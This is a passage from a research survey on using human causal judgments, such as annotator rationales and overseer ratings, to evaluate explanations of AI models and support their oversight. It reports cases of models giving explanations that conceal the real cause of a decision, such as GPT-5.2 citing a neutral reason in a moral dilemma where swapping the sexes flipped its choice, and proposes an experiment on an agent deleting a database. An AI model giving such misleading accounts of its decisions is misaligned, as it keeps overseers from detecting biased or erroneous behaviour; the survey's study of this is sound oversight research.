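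sufficiency = 1 − (confidence with the full text − confidence with only the rationale)

comprehensiveness = confidence with the full text − confidence without the rationale

Carton and colleagues set negative differences to zero, so both scores run from 0 to 1. A good explanation should score high on both. Comprehensiveness is close to a but-for test.

Human rationales often scored poorly. For RoBERTa, the most accurate of the four models tested, their comprehensiveness was only between 0.3 and 0.5. Their sufficiency was lower for RoBERTa than for much simpler models on five of the six datasets, so the rationales captured less of what RoBERTa's predictions depended on.

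Individual examples show several reasons for this. In one, the task was to check a claim about the release year of the album *No Way Out*. The human rationale left out the album's title, and sufficiency was 0.005. In another, a Wikipedia comment contained two personal attacks, and the human rationale marked only one. Deleting the marked attack lowered the model's confidence by 0.001 because the other attack was still there. A but-for test misses real causes in a disjunctive structure like this. A low comprehensiveness score can therefore mean that annotators marked too little, even though what they marked was good evidence.

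Other failures came from the models. In a third example, people sensibly marked "sits" and "laying" as the words that make two sentences contradict each other, but the model had not learned that these words conflict. In the Wikipedia dataset, the rationale for a harmless comment was often empty because there was no attack to mark. The model predicted "no attack" even for an empty text, so an empty rationale could look almost perfectly sufficient. Carton and colleagues proposed adjusting both scores for the model's prediction on an empty text. After this adjustment, the rationales for harmless comments looked barely better than an empty text.

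A low score can thus mean that people missed the words that mattered or that the model misused them. In either case, using the human rationale as an answer key is a problem. If the model relied on the wrong words, even a rationale that justifies the label well is the wrong explanation of what the model did.

Carton and colleagues also found that on four of the six datasets, models that saw only the human rationales at test time were more accurate than models that saw the full text, in at least one of two training set-ups. Human rationales can therefore be very good evidence for the right answer. They did badly by this measure on the Wikipedia comments and on a set of short film reviews called SST. The SST result is weak evidence about annotators' reasons, because the rationales in that dataset were derived by an algorithm from people's ratings of how positive or negative each phrase was,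 rather than marked by annotators.

Later work casts some doubt on the sufficiency test. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, expected models to do best on texts where the rationale alone was enough to preserve the prediction. At the extremes, most of the models they tested tended instead to be right more often when removing the surrounding text changed their confidence a lot. Kamp and colleagues conclude that sufficiency reflects how the surrounding words interact with the rationale more than it reflects the rationale's value. Carton and colleagues' low sufficiency scores are therefore weaker evidence against annotators than they first seem, though they are not evidence in the annotators' favor.

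Kamp and colleagues also built two versions of HateXplain, one that kept every word any annotator had marked and one that kept only the words all of them had marked. For all four models, the longer rationales preserved the prediction better. Words that only some annotators chose seem to carry information that models use, so requiring all annotators to agree may discard words that affect the prediction. Some of the improvement probably came from length alone, since a longer rationale leaves the model with more of the original text.

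The most direct evidence comes from *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026), which tested whether explanations that match human rationales are also more faithful. It showed the model only the 20% of words that an explanation method ranked highest, measured how much of the model's prediction survived, and repeated this with 50 random sets of the same number of words. A faithful explanation should beat most of the random sets. For each of three models, tested on about 400 sentence pairs from e-SNLI, the correlation between this result and overlap with human rationales was below 0.04 in absolute value. A sample this small could easily miss a correlation weaker than about 0.14, so a slight relationship is possible, but an overseer could still learn almost nothing about faithfulness from an overlap score.

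When Dhaini and colleagues ran their eight methods on film reviews, SHAP, which estimates each word's contribution to a prediction, agreed best with human rationales on all three measures of overlap, but it was not the best on any of the four measures of faithfulness and was the worst on one. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, also reports a trade-off between comprehensiveness and agreement with human annotations for explanations that link phrases in different parts of a text.

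Intervention doesn't provide a perfect answer key either. Basu and Chakraborty found that the verdict can depend on how researchers remove the words outside the explanation. For one model on e-SNLI, explanations beat 86.4% of random word sets when the other words were deleted, but only 42.6% when they were replaced with words from other examples. Deleting words leaves broken sentences that the model never saw in training, while replacing them can bring in new evidence. An answer key for text based on intervention is more trustworthy if several kinds of intervention agree.

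### Justifying a label and explaining a model

Annotators in these datasets usually don't see a model. They explain why a text deserves its label, and researchers then treat their answer as an explanation of why a model produced that label. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, draw a distinction that helps describe this mismatch. Causal attribution identifies the chain of events that led to a decision, while social attribution adds beliefs and goals, as when someone says that a woman drank water because she was thirsty. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people use both to explain behavior, including the behavior of models, even though a model's decision process may look nothing like a person's.

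Highlighted words can be correct as causal attribution and still mislead through social attribution. Suppose a system has one component that selects words and another that predicts the label from those words alone. The first component could determine the label itself and select words that lead the second to predict it. It could even encode the label in the positions of the words. A reader will probably assume instead that the first component summarized the text and the second based its prediction on the summary. To test whether the positions could encode the label, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate classifier to guess such systems' decisions from the positions alone. On a news dataset where random guessing is right 25% of the time, the classifier was right 35% to 42% of the time. The positions therefore contained information about the decisions, though this does not prove that the systems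 used position as a code.

The proposed remedy is a system that first makes a decision based on the full text, then selects words, and then checks that those words alone lead to the same decision. A reader can safely conclude that the highlighted words support the decision, but not that they include everything that influenced it.

Jacovi and Goldberg also invented an example in which a film review mentions a history of Iran and the writer's disappointment that the film is so short. A model wrongly labels the review negative, mainly because it associates "Iran" with negative reviews. Because people avoid giving controversial reasons such as a country's name, a component trained to imitate human rationales would highlight "disappointed" instead, making a prejudiced decision look like an innocent mistake.

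This avoidance seems to conflict with the experiments on norms, where people preferred to cite whatever broke a rule. The likely reason is that someone who says the professor caused the pen shortage is criticizing another person, while an annotator who marks "Iran" as the reason for a negative label may seem to endorse the prejudice. If so, norms could lead annotators to mark forbidden causes too readily in answer keys about other agents' failures and too rarely in those that justify their own labels. This is an inference from an invented example and experiments on other tasks, and none of the datasets described here tests it.

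Jacovi and Goldberg reject plausibility as a goal for explanations of AI. They argue that a person who asks for an explanation wants to understand the decision, and that a system designed to sound convincing serves a different purpose. Scoring explanations by their overlap with human rationales rewards sounding convincing, most clearly when the model is wrong. Dhaini and colleagues give the example of a film review that a model misclassified: "A masterpiece of how not to make a movie". If annotators marked "how not to make a movie" as the reason the review is negative, and the word "masterpiece" misled the model, then the faithful explanation of the error, "masterpiece", would score 0.

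### Ratings of features inside a model

Human judgments also help researchers evaluate explanations of a model's internal parts. A common tool, the sparse autoencoder, breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of "features", each ideally responding to one concept. Researchers or language models then describe each feature in words. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *DECODE* that these descriptions have no ground truth to check against, because nobody specified what the features should mean.

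A description can also concern different parts of a causal chain. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, give the example of a feature that activates when a text mentions cats and makes the model more likely to produce words such as "cute". It could be called a cat feature, after what activates it, or a cuteness feature, after its effect. They found that the two kinds of description differed in meaning for 70.7% of the features that had reliable descriptions of both kinds. A reviewer who looks only at the texts that activate a feature could therefore approve a description that omits the feature's effect on the model's behavior.

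Liu and colleagues intervened on each feature to find its effects, then used a language model to score how well a written explanation connected the feature's triggers to those effects. To check the scores, two researchers rated explanations of 40 features without seeing the language model's scores or each other's. Their ratings correlated with the language model's scores at 0.81 and 0.78, which is good evidence that it judged explanations much as they did. This check cannot reveal a bias shared by the language model and both researchers. The scale may encourage such a bias because it gives high marks only for a clear connection in meaning between triggers and effects, while a network trained on text may also make connections that people don't find meaningful.

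Kim and colleagues use consensus in place of the missing ground truth. Their software compares feature descriptions from three language models using three kinds of automatic score, and people then judge a small number of features by hand. A classifier learns from these judgments and labels the rest. Three experts took part in the case study, which covered 16,384 features. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that language models may agree because they share a bias, so they added the automatic scores and the human judgments. But the classifier would copy any regular preference in the human judgments, such as a habit of accepting descriptions that name the most unusual thing in a set of examples. Nobody has shown that experts have this habit when they judge features.

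With only two or three reviewers, as in these studies, the outcome also depends heavily on who they are.

### Telling causal selection apart from other errors

A human label can be wrong as an explanation of a model for reasons unrelated to causal selection. Most obviously, annotators know nothing about the model. In the film review above, they would have no way to know that "masterpiece" misled the model, so they could give the wrong explanation even if they had no causal-selection biases.

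Annotators may also lack knowledge of the task, or face a question with no clear answer. Brandl and Eberle had three people mark evidence for and against claims about climate change, and agreement between pairs of annotators averaged only 0.36. One claim was that the polar bear population has been growing, with no mention of when or where. Some of the evidence gave specific dates, and one passage mentioned bears without indicating which kind. People who disagree about such a passage may be reading the claim differently. Even high agreement would not have shown that the labels were correct, since annotators with the same bias agree with each other.

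People also don't always know why they reached a judgment. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) cites research in which people gave convincing reasons for choices whose outcomes the experimenters had secretly switched. An annotator may label a post as hate speech because of its overall tone and then mark the most quotable word. The rationale would then be a poor record even of the annotator's own reasoning.

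These errors should produce different patterns in the data. If annotators disagree because they are careless, adding more annotators should improve the answer key. Better training should reduce errors that come from not knowing the task. If the errors come from not knowing the model, the same key should fit some models much better than others. If annotators share a causal-selection bias, which words they mark should depend on how normal each word is, and adding more annotators with that bias enlarges the majority for the biased answer.

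This is hard to see in existing datasets because unusual words are often the influential ones. A slur in a social media post is rare, breaks a social norm, and probably has a large effect on a model that detects hate speech. Annotators who mark the slur could be responding to any of these properties, and their labels would be the same.

The direction of the bias should also depend on the task. Carton and colleagues deleted words from rationales at random and measured how quickly the scores fell. In film reviews and Wikipedia comments, the rationales contained many redundant words, so one word could often substitute for another. In e-SNLI and a reading comprehension dataset, the model's predictions tended to depend on several parts of a rationale together. If the same is true of annotators' judgments, the formulas predict that annotators will favor ordinary words in the reviews and comments,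 and unusual words in the other two datasets. Instructions to mark every relevant word should weaken both effects, because annotators then have less reason to choose among words.

None of the papers discussed here reports a dataset that records how common or how acceptable each candidate cause is. The claim that causal selection biases answer keys is therefore a prediction from psychology, and no study described here has measured the bias. Much of the necessary information would be fairly easy to add to an existing dataset. Researchers could count how often each word appears in similar texts, ask a separate group of people which words break a norm, and use several kinds of intervention to estimate each word's effect on a model. They could then check whether annotators marked abnormal words at a different rate from normal words with equal effects. For agent failures, they would need the same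 information about actions and settings, such as how often agents have write permission and whether company policy allows it.

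## Studies of people judging model explanations

Overseers judge explanations of what a particular model did, which most dataset annotators do not. To tell whether overseers accept the right explanations, researchers need a check that does not depend on human opinion. Some change the model's own text, and others test whether people who read an explanation can predict what the model does next.

### Tracing influence through reasoning text

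Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether readers can tell which sentences in a model's reasoning text influenced a later sentence. Two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, each solved 15 grade-school math problems, which produced 30 reasoning texts. A deletion test then fixed the right answers:

1. Choose a target sentence and an earlier candidate sentence, with at least one sentence between them. (If the candidate came directly before the target, the model would just write the candidate again.)
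2. Delete the candidate, keep everything else before the target, and let the model write the next sentence again.
3. Have another language model score the similarity of the new sentence and the original target. A score of 2 or less out of 10 means that the candidate influenced the target, and a score of 8 or more means that it did not.

The models always output the most probable next word, so random variation could not cause a difference. The researchers also checked a sample of 200 sentences by hand and found no errors in the similarity judgments.

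Each of the 50 test questions showed a math problem, the model's reasoning up to the target, and four marked sentences. Participants had to pick the only one of the four that had influenced the target. As a hint, they saw how the target would begin if the model wrote it without the influential sentence. All 80 participants had at least a bachelor's degree and could earn a bonus for a good score.

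Participants were right 29.0% of the time on average, compared with 25% for guessing. The best participant scored 48% and the worst 12%. A background in science or engineering made no significant difference, and neither did experience with AI or the time spent on a question.

Pooling the answers helped only a little. On 25 of the questions, at least half of the participants chose the same sentence. The paper's abstract gives the accuracy of these majority choices as 42%, but the main text gives 40%. The correct figure must be 40%, because 10 correct answers out of 25 is 40% and no whole number of answers gives 42%. This is weak evidence that agreement helps, since guessing would get 10 or more right about 7% of the time.

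The average combines participants' very different scores on the two models' texts, 37.8% for DeepSeek-R1 and 20.9% for Qwen-3. People who are guessing don't do reliably worse than chance, so something about the Qwen-3 questions must have drawn participants toward the wrong sentences. The cause could be a feature of the model or of the 25 or so questions that happened to come from it.

### Why readers miss influential sentences

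In one question, James runs three 60-meter sprints three times a week, and the target is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The influential sentence was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without it, the model began to discuss what it should find first. Deleting one of the marked sentences, which restates the whole problem, including the 60 meters, made no real difference, even though it looks like the obvious source.

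Causal selection could explain why people miss such a sentence. Reasoning text is full of stock phrases like this one, so people may overlook them just as they overlook oxygen when explaining a forest fire. Levy and colleagues print four questions in which most participants agreed on a wrong answer. Two fit this explanation, because the influential sentences were "Okay, let's see" and a remark about breaking the problem into parts. But in the other two, the influential sentences stated facts from the problem, such as the number of sheep in Seattle.

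People seem to look for a sentence on the same subject as the target, a simpler explanation that fits the examples better. When the target said that a 100% increase is doubling, the most popular choice was an earlier sentence about a 100% increase doubling a value. This approach also produced right answers. For the target "Let me calculate 25% of 16", for example, most people correctly chose the sentence that worked out that 16 students remained.

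Stock phrases are both common and nearly empty of content, so the test can't show which property leads people to overlook them. Researchers could roughly check this with the existing data by measuring how often each influential sentence appears in other reasoning texts and how many words it shares with its target. If people missed common sentences more often than rarer ones with the same overlap, how common a sentence is would be part of the explanation.

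The participants' task also differed from causal selection as psychologists study it, in which people choose among several real causes. Here, only one of the four sentences had any influence according to the deletion test. If causal selection affected participants' answers, it must have done so by making ordinary sentences seem to have no influence.

Levy and colleagues conclude that models use language by very different rules from people. On this reading, the sprint example shows a real dependence that no sensible reader would expect. The other possibility is that the deletion test creates some of the strangeness. There are several reasons to take it seriously:

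- **Repeated information.** The 60 meters also appear in the problem itself, which may make the structure disjunctive. Deleting the sentence that most readers would pick would then change nothing, even if the model had copied the number from it. This doesn't explain every case, because the number of sheep in Seattle was also available elsewhere in the text and deleting the sentence still mattered.
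- **Near ties.** A model that always picks the most probable word can switch to a different sentence after a tiny change in probability. The test would record this as a complete change of meaning. Sampling many continuations would show how large the influence really was.
- **Unnatural text.** Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that removing a single comma can change a model's output, and that altered inputs can cause odd behavior when they read unnaturally. A sentence may therefore seem influential because its absence leaves a strange gap.
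- **The choice of outcome.** The test asks what changed the next sentence, while overseers usually want to know what changed the answer. Both models solved all of the problems, and a different next sentence may well have led to the same solution.

*Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026) tested models on puzzles about invented words. Each puzzle required the model to follow a chain of two to six facts and write down each intermediate result. When the researchers replaced one result in the text written by the model Qwen3-4B, its final answer changed to the one implied by the new result in 88.2% of cases. When they instead left the text alone and copied in the model's internal activity from a run with the other result (activation patching), the answer changed as predicted in 76.9% of cases. Editing text may therefore exaggerate how much a step matters.

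Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane swapped steps instead of deleting them, so their figures don't give an error rate for the deletion test. But a reader who assumed that each stated result affected the answer would be right about Qwen3-4B most of the time, which is evidence against the idea that written steps generally work in ways people would never guess. That assumption is riskier with the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, where the share of steps that passed the patching test fell from 68% in two-step puzzles to 30% in six-step puzzles.

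The 29% figure is good evidence that people can't predict the outcome of a deletion test, but weaker evidence that they misunderstand why a model gave its answer.

### When approval and accuracy come apart

Overseers usually read an explanation and form an opinion of it, and they rarely have to guess which sentence influenced another. Several studies have compared such opinions with how much the explanations helped their readers.

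Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high school graduates exam problems in math, physics and chemistry, which most of them could not solve. Each person judged eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, half of them wrong. Five groups of 25 people each saw a different kind of explanation or none. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote the arguments about the answers afterwards.

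| Explanation | Rated helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Model's own reasoning text | 56.5% | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the reasoning text | 64.0% | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 83.0% | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 72.4% | 67.7% | 46.9% |

When people rated how well different texts explained how the AI reached its answer, they gave the highest ratings to arguments from a model that had not produced the answer. They gave the lowest ratings to the text the original model wrote while working towards its answer. That reasoning text may not be faithful to how the model reached its answer, but there is even less reason to expect faithfulness from an argument that another model writes afterwards.

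People who saw the reasoning text accepted more of the correct answers than people who saw no explanation, but almost exactly the same share of the wrong ones. These figures don't support the abstract's stronger claim that reasoning text makes people accept answers whether or not they are correct. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so even the gap between 46.9% and 58.0% could be due to chance.

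Participants accepted answers more often when they found the explanation helpful. When they rated the reasoning text as helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers, and 55.8% of their verdicts were correct. When they rated it as unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% of the answers, and 66.7% of their verdicts were correct. Helpful reasoning may lead people to accept an answer, but people who already think an answer is right may also find its reasoning more helpful.

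Explanations can also raise people's confidence much more than their accuracy. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, showed 28 volunteers a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer, then asked them to predict its answer to a related question. When the volunteers also read GPT-4's explanation, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, which could be due to chance, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. One explanation misled a participant by comparing mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, which the participant took to mean that GPT-4 would answer that police officers are in danger.

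Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) studied persuasion more directly in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, collecting 3,000 human ratings of answers to commonsense questions. For a question about where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private, the listed answer was "bedroom". GPT-4o wrote one argument for each answer (a bedroom is private) and one against it (many people share one). People read one or both arguments, then rated the answer's plausibility from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). The researchers compared these ratings with earlier ones from people who had seen no argument.

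Arguments against correct answers lowered those answers' ratings by 1.39 points in one set of questions and 1.08 in the other. Arguments for wrong answers raised their ratings by 0.47 and 0.45. Surprisingly, arguments for correct answers also lowered their ratings, by 0.26 and 0.44. Palta and colleagues suggest that an argument for something obvious makes people wonder whether it is obvious after all. This fits Harding and colleagues' communication model, in which listeners draw conclusions from what a speaker chooses to say.

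Herrewijnen and colleagues cite this as one of two studies showing that people find wrong self-explanations persuasive, but that slightly overstates the result. GPT-4o argued for and against answers on request and did not explain its own mistakes. People also rated the answers rather than the arguments, so the study shows that model-written arguments can change beliefs but doesn't show which explanations people accept.

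### The effect of what people already believe

Researchers worried about human evaluations of explanations well before reasoning models existed. Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its content fits what one already believes. González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021) warned in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* that this bias can make explanations look more useful than they are. If a model usually gives the right answer, people can predict its behavior from their own knowledge and ignore the explanation.

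In one study, people predicted which words a model would pick from a passage to answer a question. One model was usually right. The researchers had trained a second model to follow a silly rule, picking the first place in the passage where the question's last word appeared. Without explanations, people's predictions about the second model matched its actual answer only 16% of the time and the correct answer 48% of the time. They kept expecting sensible answers even though they saw the model's actual choice after each prediction.

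Highlighting the words that most influenced the model helped a lot, but the better highlighting method depended on the model. For the good model, people correctly predicted 84% of answers with a method called integrated gradients and 79% with a simpler one. For the silly model, they predicted 58% with integrated gradients and 69% with the simpler method. Researchers who tested only the good model would therefore have chosen the method that was worse at revealing unexpected behavior, which is the behavior overseers most need explained.

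The wording of an explanation can also affect how satisfied people are with it, even when the named cause stays the same. In *Features of Explainability*, Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022) asked 127 people to predict whether a simulated app would judge someone to be over the legal alcohol limit for driving. After each of 40 practice predictions, one group read a causal explanation, such as "John is over the limit because he drank 4 units." Another group read a counterfactual explanation, such as that John would have been under the limit with 3 units instead of 4. A third group learned only the result. Everyone then made 40 more predictions without help.

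| Group | Correct predictions | Satisfaction | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual explanation | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal explanation | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Result only | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

People were clearly more satisfied with the counterfactual explanations than with the causal ones, but the small difference in accuracy between the two groups was not statistically significant. People were slightly less satisfied with causal explanations than with no explanation, but this difference was not significant either. The preference for counterfactuals may be partly reasonable, because the counterfactual version adds the fact that one unit less would have been enough. Warren and colleagues think the causal version may have disappointed people because it added nothing to what they could already see.

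People might also fail to notice when explanations become more faithful. In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) ranked the words in a question by how much they influenced a model's answer, and again by how much they influenced its explanation. They then trained models to prefer explanations for which the two rankings agreed. For one model and one set of commonsense questions, the average correlation between the rankings rose from 0.18 to 0.21. Three annotators rated the plausibility of 80 explanations from several models and datasets, giving an average of 2.92 out of 3 for the original models and 2.88 for the trained ones.

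Admoni and colleagues describe the ratings as a sanity check that training had not damaged the explanations. The scores were so close to the maximum that they could hardly have shown an improvement. The scores from before training are more informative, because explanations were rated almost fully plausible even though the words that influenced them only weakly matched the words that influenced the answers.

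That weak match may partly reflect how the researchers measured influence. A second method gave a correlation of about 0.43 for the same model and questions before training. Ranking five explanations of the same answer with each method gave the same top explanation only about a fifth of the time, the rate expected by chance. The study therefore can't establish how faithful the explanations were, but it does show that plausibility ratings provide little information about faithfulness.

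### Evidence that self-explanations help

The strongest evidence in favor of self-explanations comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They reason that a faithful explanation should reveal how a model makes decisions, and so help someone predict what the model does in similar cases. Suppose a model says that a patient has heart disease and explains why. A predictor sees the answer and a second patient who differs in one or two details, such as age. It predicts the model's answer for the second patient, once without the explanation and once with it.

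An explanation can't improve accuracy much if the predictor is already nearly always right. Mayne and colleagues therefore divide the improvement by the largest improvement possible:

normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, for example, the gain is 30% (6 of a possible 20 points). A gain of 100% means perfect prediction, and a negative gain means the explanations made predictions worse.

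The researchers tested 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 7,000 pairs of cases about subjects such as health, income and moral dilemmas. Five other language models of moderate size made the predictions. Explanations improved the predictions for every model tested, with gains of 11% to 37%. Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable because the tested models didn't always give the same answer to the same question. For one model, even a perfect predictor would have reached a gain of only about 78%.

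Despite the average gain, some explanations fail badly. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if it leads all five predictors to the wrong prediction. This happened in 15% of cases for the smallest model and in about 6% to 9% for the leading ones. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue and explained that, with equal numbers on both sides, it would not take active measures. Nothing in that explanation would have given an overseer a reason to object, but when the researchers swapped the men and the women, GPT-5.2 swerved.

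This is the kind of concealment that Jacovi and Goldberg worried about with their invented film review, where a respectable reason hides a prejudiced one. But it was not the general pattern. When the task was to guess whether someone had a high income, explanations were more likely to mislead if the two people differed in education or occupation, which are acceptable reasons for the guess, but not if they differed in sex, race or age.

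Mayne and colleagues also replaced each self-explanation with one written by an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, for example from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family. They take the difference as evidence that models have information about themselves that outsiders lack. But any sensible account of why someone would give that answer seems to provide most of the benefit.

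It is also unclear how much a human overseer would benefit, since the predictors were all language models. Applying the same formula to Hong and Roth's volunteers gives a gain of about 5%. The comparison is rough, because the volunteers read explanations from an older model and answered different kinds of questions. But explanations may well contain useful information that people fail to extract.

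The gain also depends on which cases researchers ask people to predict, and that choice can favor one selected cause over another. In the invented database case, suppose a reader treats whatever cause an explanation names as the only cause. A reader who is told about the ambiguous instruction will expect a deletion whenever an instruction is ambiguous, and will be right in 99 of 100 ordinary runs. A reader who is told about the write permission will expect a deletion whenever that permission is present, and will be right in only 19. If researchers test the four combinations of instruction and permission equally often, both readers will be right three times out of four.

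Testing on ordinary runs therefore rewards explanations that name the rare cause, even though the deletion needed both the rare cause and the common one. Mayne and colleagues take their cases from real data, which should have some of this effect, although they also ensure a mix of outcomes. On such a test, an overseer's preference for rare causes would look like good judgment. The preference does help predict ordinary runs, but it would be a poor guide to whether an explanation of one particular run is correct.

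### The missing experiment

None of these studies varies how normal or controllable the named cause is while holding its influence on a real model fixed. The sentences in Levy and colleagues' test differ in many ways besides how ordinary they look. Palod and colleagues compared kinds of explanation, not kinds of cause. Warren and colleagues came a little closer, because their explanations named some factors that a driver could have controlled, such as the number of drinks, and others that nobody could, such as the driver's sex. But each participant rated satisfaction only once, at the end, so we can't tell from the ratings whether people preferred explanations that named controllable factors. We know of no experiment that isolates the effect of normality or controllability in this way, though one may exist.

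The gap matters more if designers build people's preferences into AI systems. Miller suggests that a system able to recognize abnormal events could give better explanations, and that concepts such as controllability could also help. Such a system would name the causes people expect to hear about. Only an experiment can show whether people would then be worse at noticing wrong explanations.

The experiment would need a model whose behavior has two causes of equal, known influence. Researchers could run a coding agent on an isolated copy of a company's systems and look for cases where it deletes a database only when the instruction is ambiguous and a note in the project files wrongly says the database is a spare copy. They would rerun the agent many times with both factors, with each one alone, and with neither. A case would qualify only if removing each factor on its own reduced deletions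 by about the same amount. They should also remove each factor in more than one way, for instance by deleting the note in some runs and rewording it in others.

The researchers would then ask the agent many times why it deleted the database and keep the answers that name only one of the two causes. If the agent nearly always names both, they would have to shorten its answers, which would make the explanations partly the researchers' own work. The explanations should also match in length, tone and form, since Warren and colleagues' participants responded so differently to two ways of naming the same factor.

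To vary statistical normality, the researchers would show each overseer a log of 100 earlier runs. The note would be present in 90 runs and the instruction ambiguous in 10, or the note in 10 and the ambiguous instruction in 90. Both logs can contain nine deletions and consist of real runs, so the researchers would not need to deceive anyone. To vary the prescriptive norm, they would keep the log the same and change whether company policy forbids such notes or forbids vague instructions.

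A separate comparison would vary only whether anyone at the company could edit the note. Some overseers would read that any employee could have corrected it, and others that a supplier's software wrote it and nobody at the company could edit it. People may see less reason to blame anyone for a note that nobody could edit, so a separate group should rate blame so researchers can check whether it explains any effect of control.

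Some of the explanations should be false. The researchers could add a factor that reruns show to be irrelevant, such as a routine backup running at the time, and make it rare in some logs and common in others. If overseers accept the backup as an explanation more often when backups are rare, they are accepting a false explanation because it is unusual. That would be a much more serious problem for oversight than only preferring the rarer of two true causes, where the harm may be limited.

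The study should also vary the wording of the question, as in the test suggested earlier for annotators. One group would judge whether the database would have survived this run without the named factor, and a second group would judge whether the explanation names the cause. If normality affects only the second group's answers, better questions might remove most of the bias.

A version in which either factor alone is enough to cause a deletion would test whether the effect is causal selection. The formulas predict that overseers will then prefer the common factor, whereas a liking for unusual details would leave their preference unchanged. The first group would have to judge here whether the named factor would have been enough alone, because neither factor passes the but-for test when both are present.

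Such an experiment would have to be larger than most of the ones described here. If normality raised acceptance from 55% to 65%, researchers would need about 370 people in each of two groups, with one verdict per person, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also need to use many incidents, because people might react to details peculiar to one story, and to include engineers as well as members of the public. After each verdict, the overseers could predict what the agent would do in a few new runs, including some with unusual combinations of factors. Their predictions would show whether the explanations they accepted had taught them anything about the agent.

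## Model judges that learn from human causal judgments

Language models now grade many explanations that people would once have read. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, attribute this to the cost of human evaluation, which does not scale. Developers also use model judges to rank or filter reasoning text for training other models. Mittal and Arike (2026), in *C²-Faith*, warn that unfaithful reasoning can spread if the judge misses it.

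A model judge could pick up human causal-selection biases in at least two ways. First, it learns from text in which people explain events by naming one or two causes. Second, researchers tend to trust a judge when its scores match human ratings, as Liu and colleagues did when they checked a model's scores for feature explanations against their own scores. If the human ratings depend on how normal the named cause is, a judge with the same preference will look better than one without it.

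### A benchmark that rewards causal selection

BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, includes a causal judgment task. Each question tells a short story and asks, for example, whether one event caused another. The model has to answer as a typical person would. In a question reprinted in *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024), a machine short-circuits only if a black wire and a red wire both touch its battery, and the model must judge whether the black wire caused the short circuit. In another question, a maintenance worker forgets to oil a factory machine, and it breaks down. According to the answer key in the copy of the dataset hosted on Hugging Face, this lapse was a cause of the breakdown.

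The labels come from psychology experiments on people. According to *Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning*, the task contains 190 stories from 30 papers. BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of the more difficult tasks, uses 187 of the stories, 141 with questions about causes and 46 about whether someone acted intentionally.

This makes the task more likely to represent people's judgments than some other parts of BIG-Bench. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) gave 117 people questions from seven other BIG-Bench tasks and two further benchmarks. On average, the participants' answers matched the official ones only 69.7% of the time.

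A model can score well on the causal judgment task by copying people's preference for abnormal causes. *SCULPT* (2024), a paper on improving long prompts, includes a prompt that tells the model to consider whether people judge norm violations to be more causal. That advice is sensible for predicting what people will say, but it would be bad for a judge that has to decide whether an explanation reports what produced a model's behavior.

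Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025), in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, show how easily the two aims get mixed up. Their harder version of the task includes the story about two people whose simultaneous logins delete emails, here called Alice and Zoe. Only Alice has permission to log in that morning. Google's model Gemini 2.0 Flash answered that Alice caused the deletion, because it needed both logins. This answer passes the but-for test, yet Kazemi and colleagues discuss it as a failure to understand how norms affect human judgments. (Their table of examples lists "Yes" as the correct answer, which would make the model right, but their discussion clearly treats it as wrong.)

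Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 45% of the 142 causal judgment questions correctly. The possible answers were "yes", "no" and "ambiguous", which was the correct answer for stories that divided people almost evenly. The model missed 44 of the 45 ambiguous questions. It was right on 38 of the 48 questions where most people said yes, but on only 25 of the 49 where most said no. Kazemi and colleagues conclude that the model has trouble recognizing when there is no causal relationship. But some of its errors on the "no" questions may be like the one about Alice, where people said no about something that did contribute.

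The benchmark also has 58 questions, with expert-checked answers, about whether an event was a necessary or sufficient cause. The model got 71% of these right, compared with 50% for guessing. An overseer would want a judge to do well on these questions and to keep them separate from questions about what most people would say.

### How closely models have matched people

*MoCa* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to find out which features of a story drive a model's causal judgments. The researchers collected 144 causal stories from 20 psychology papers and got 25 yes-or-no answers to each from people online. Nearly a third of the stories (46) had no clear answer, with between 40% and 60% of people saying yes. Two experts then labeled each story for six factors, including whether the event was normal, which kind of norm was involved, and whether the causes were conjunctive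 or disjunctive.

GPT-4 came closest to people overall, matching 43.1% of the answers when "ambiguous" was one of three options. This was not much of an achievement, since always answering "no" would have matched 34.7%. To measure the influence of each factor, Nie and colleagues compared how often people or models said yes in stories with and without it:

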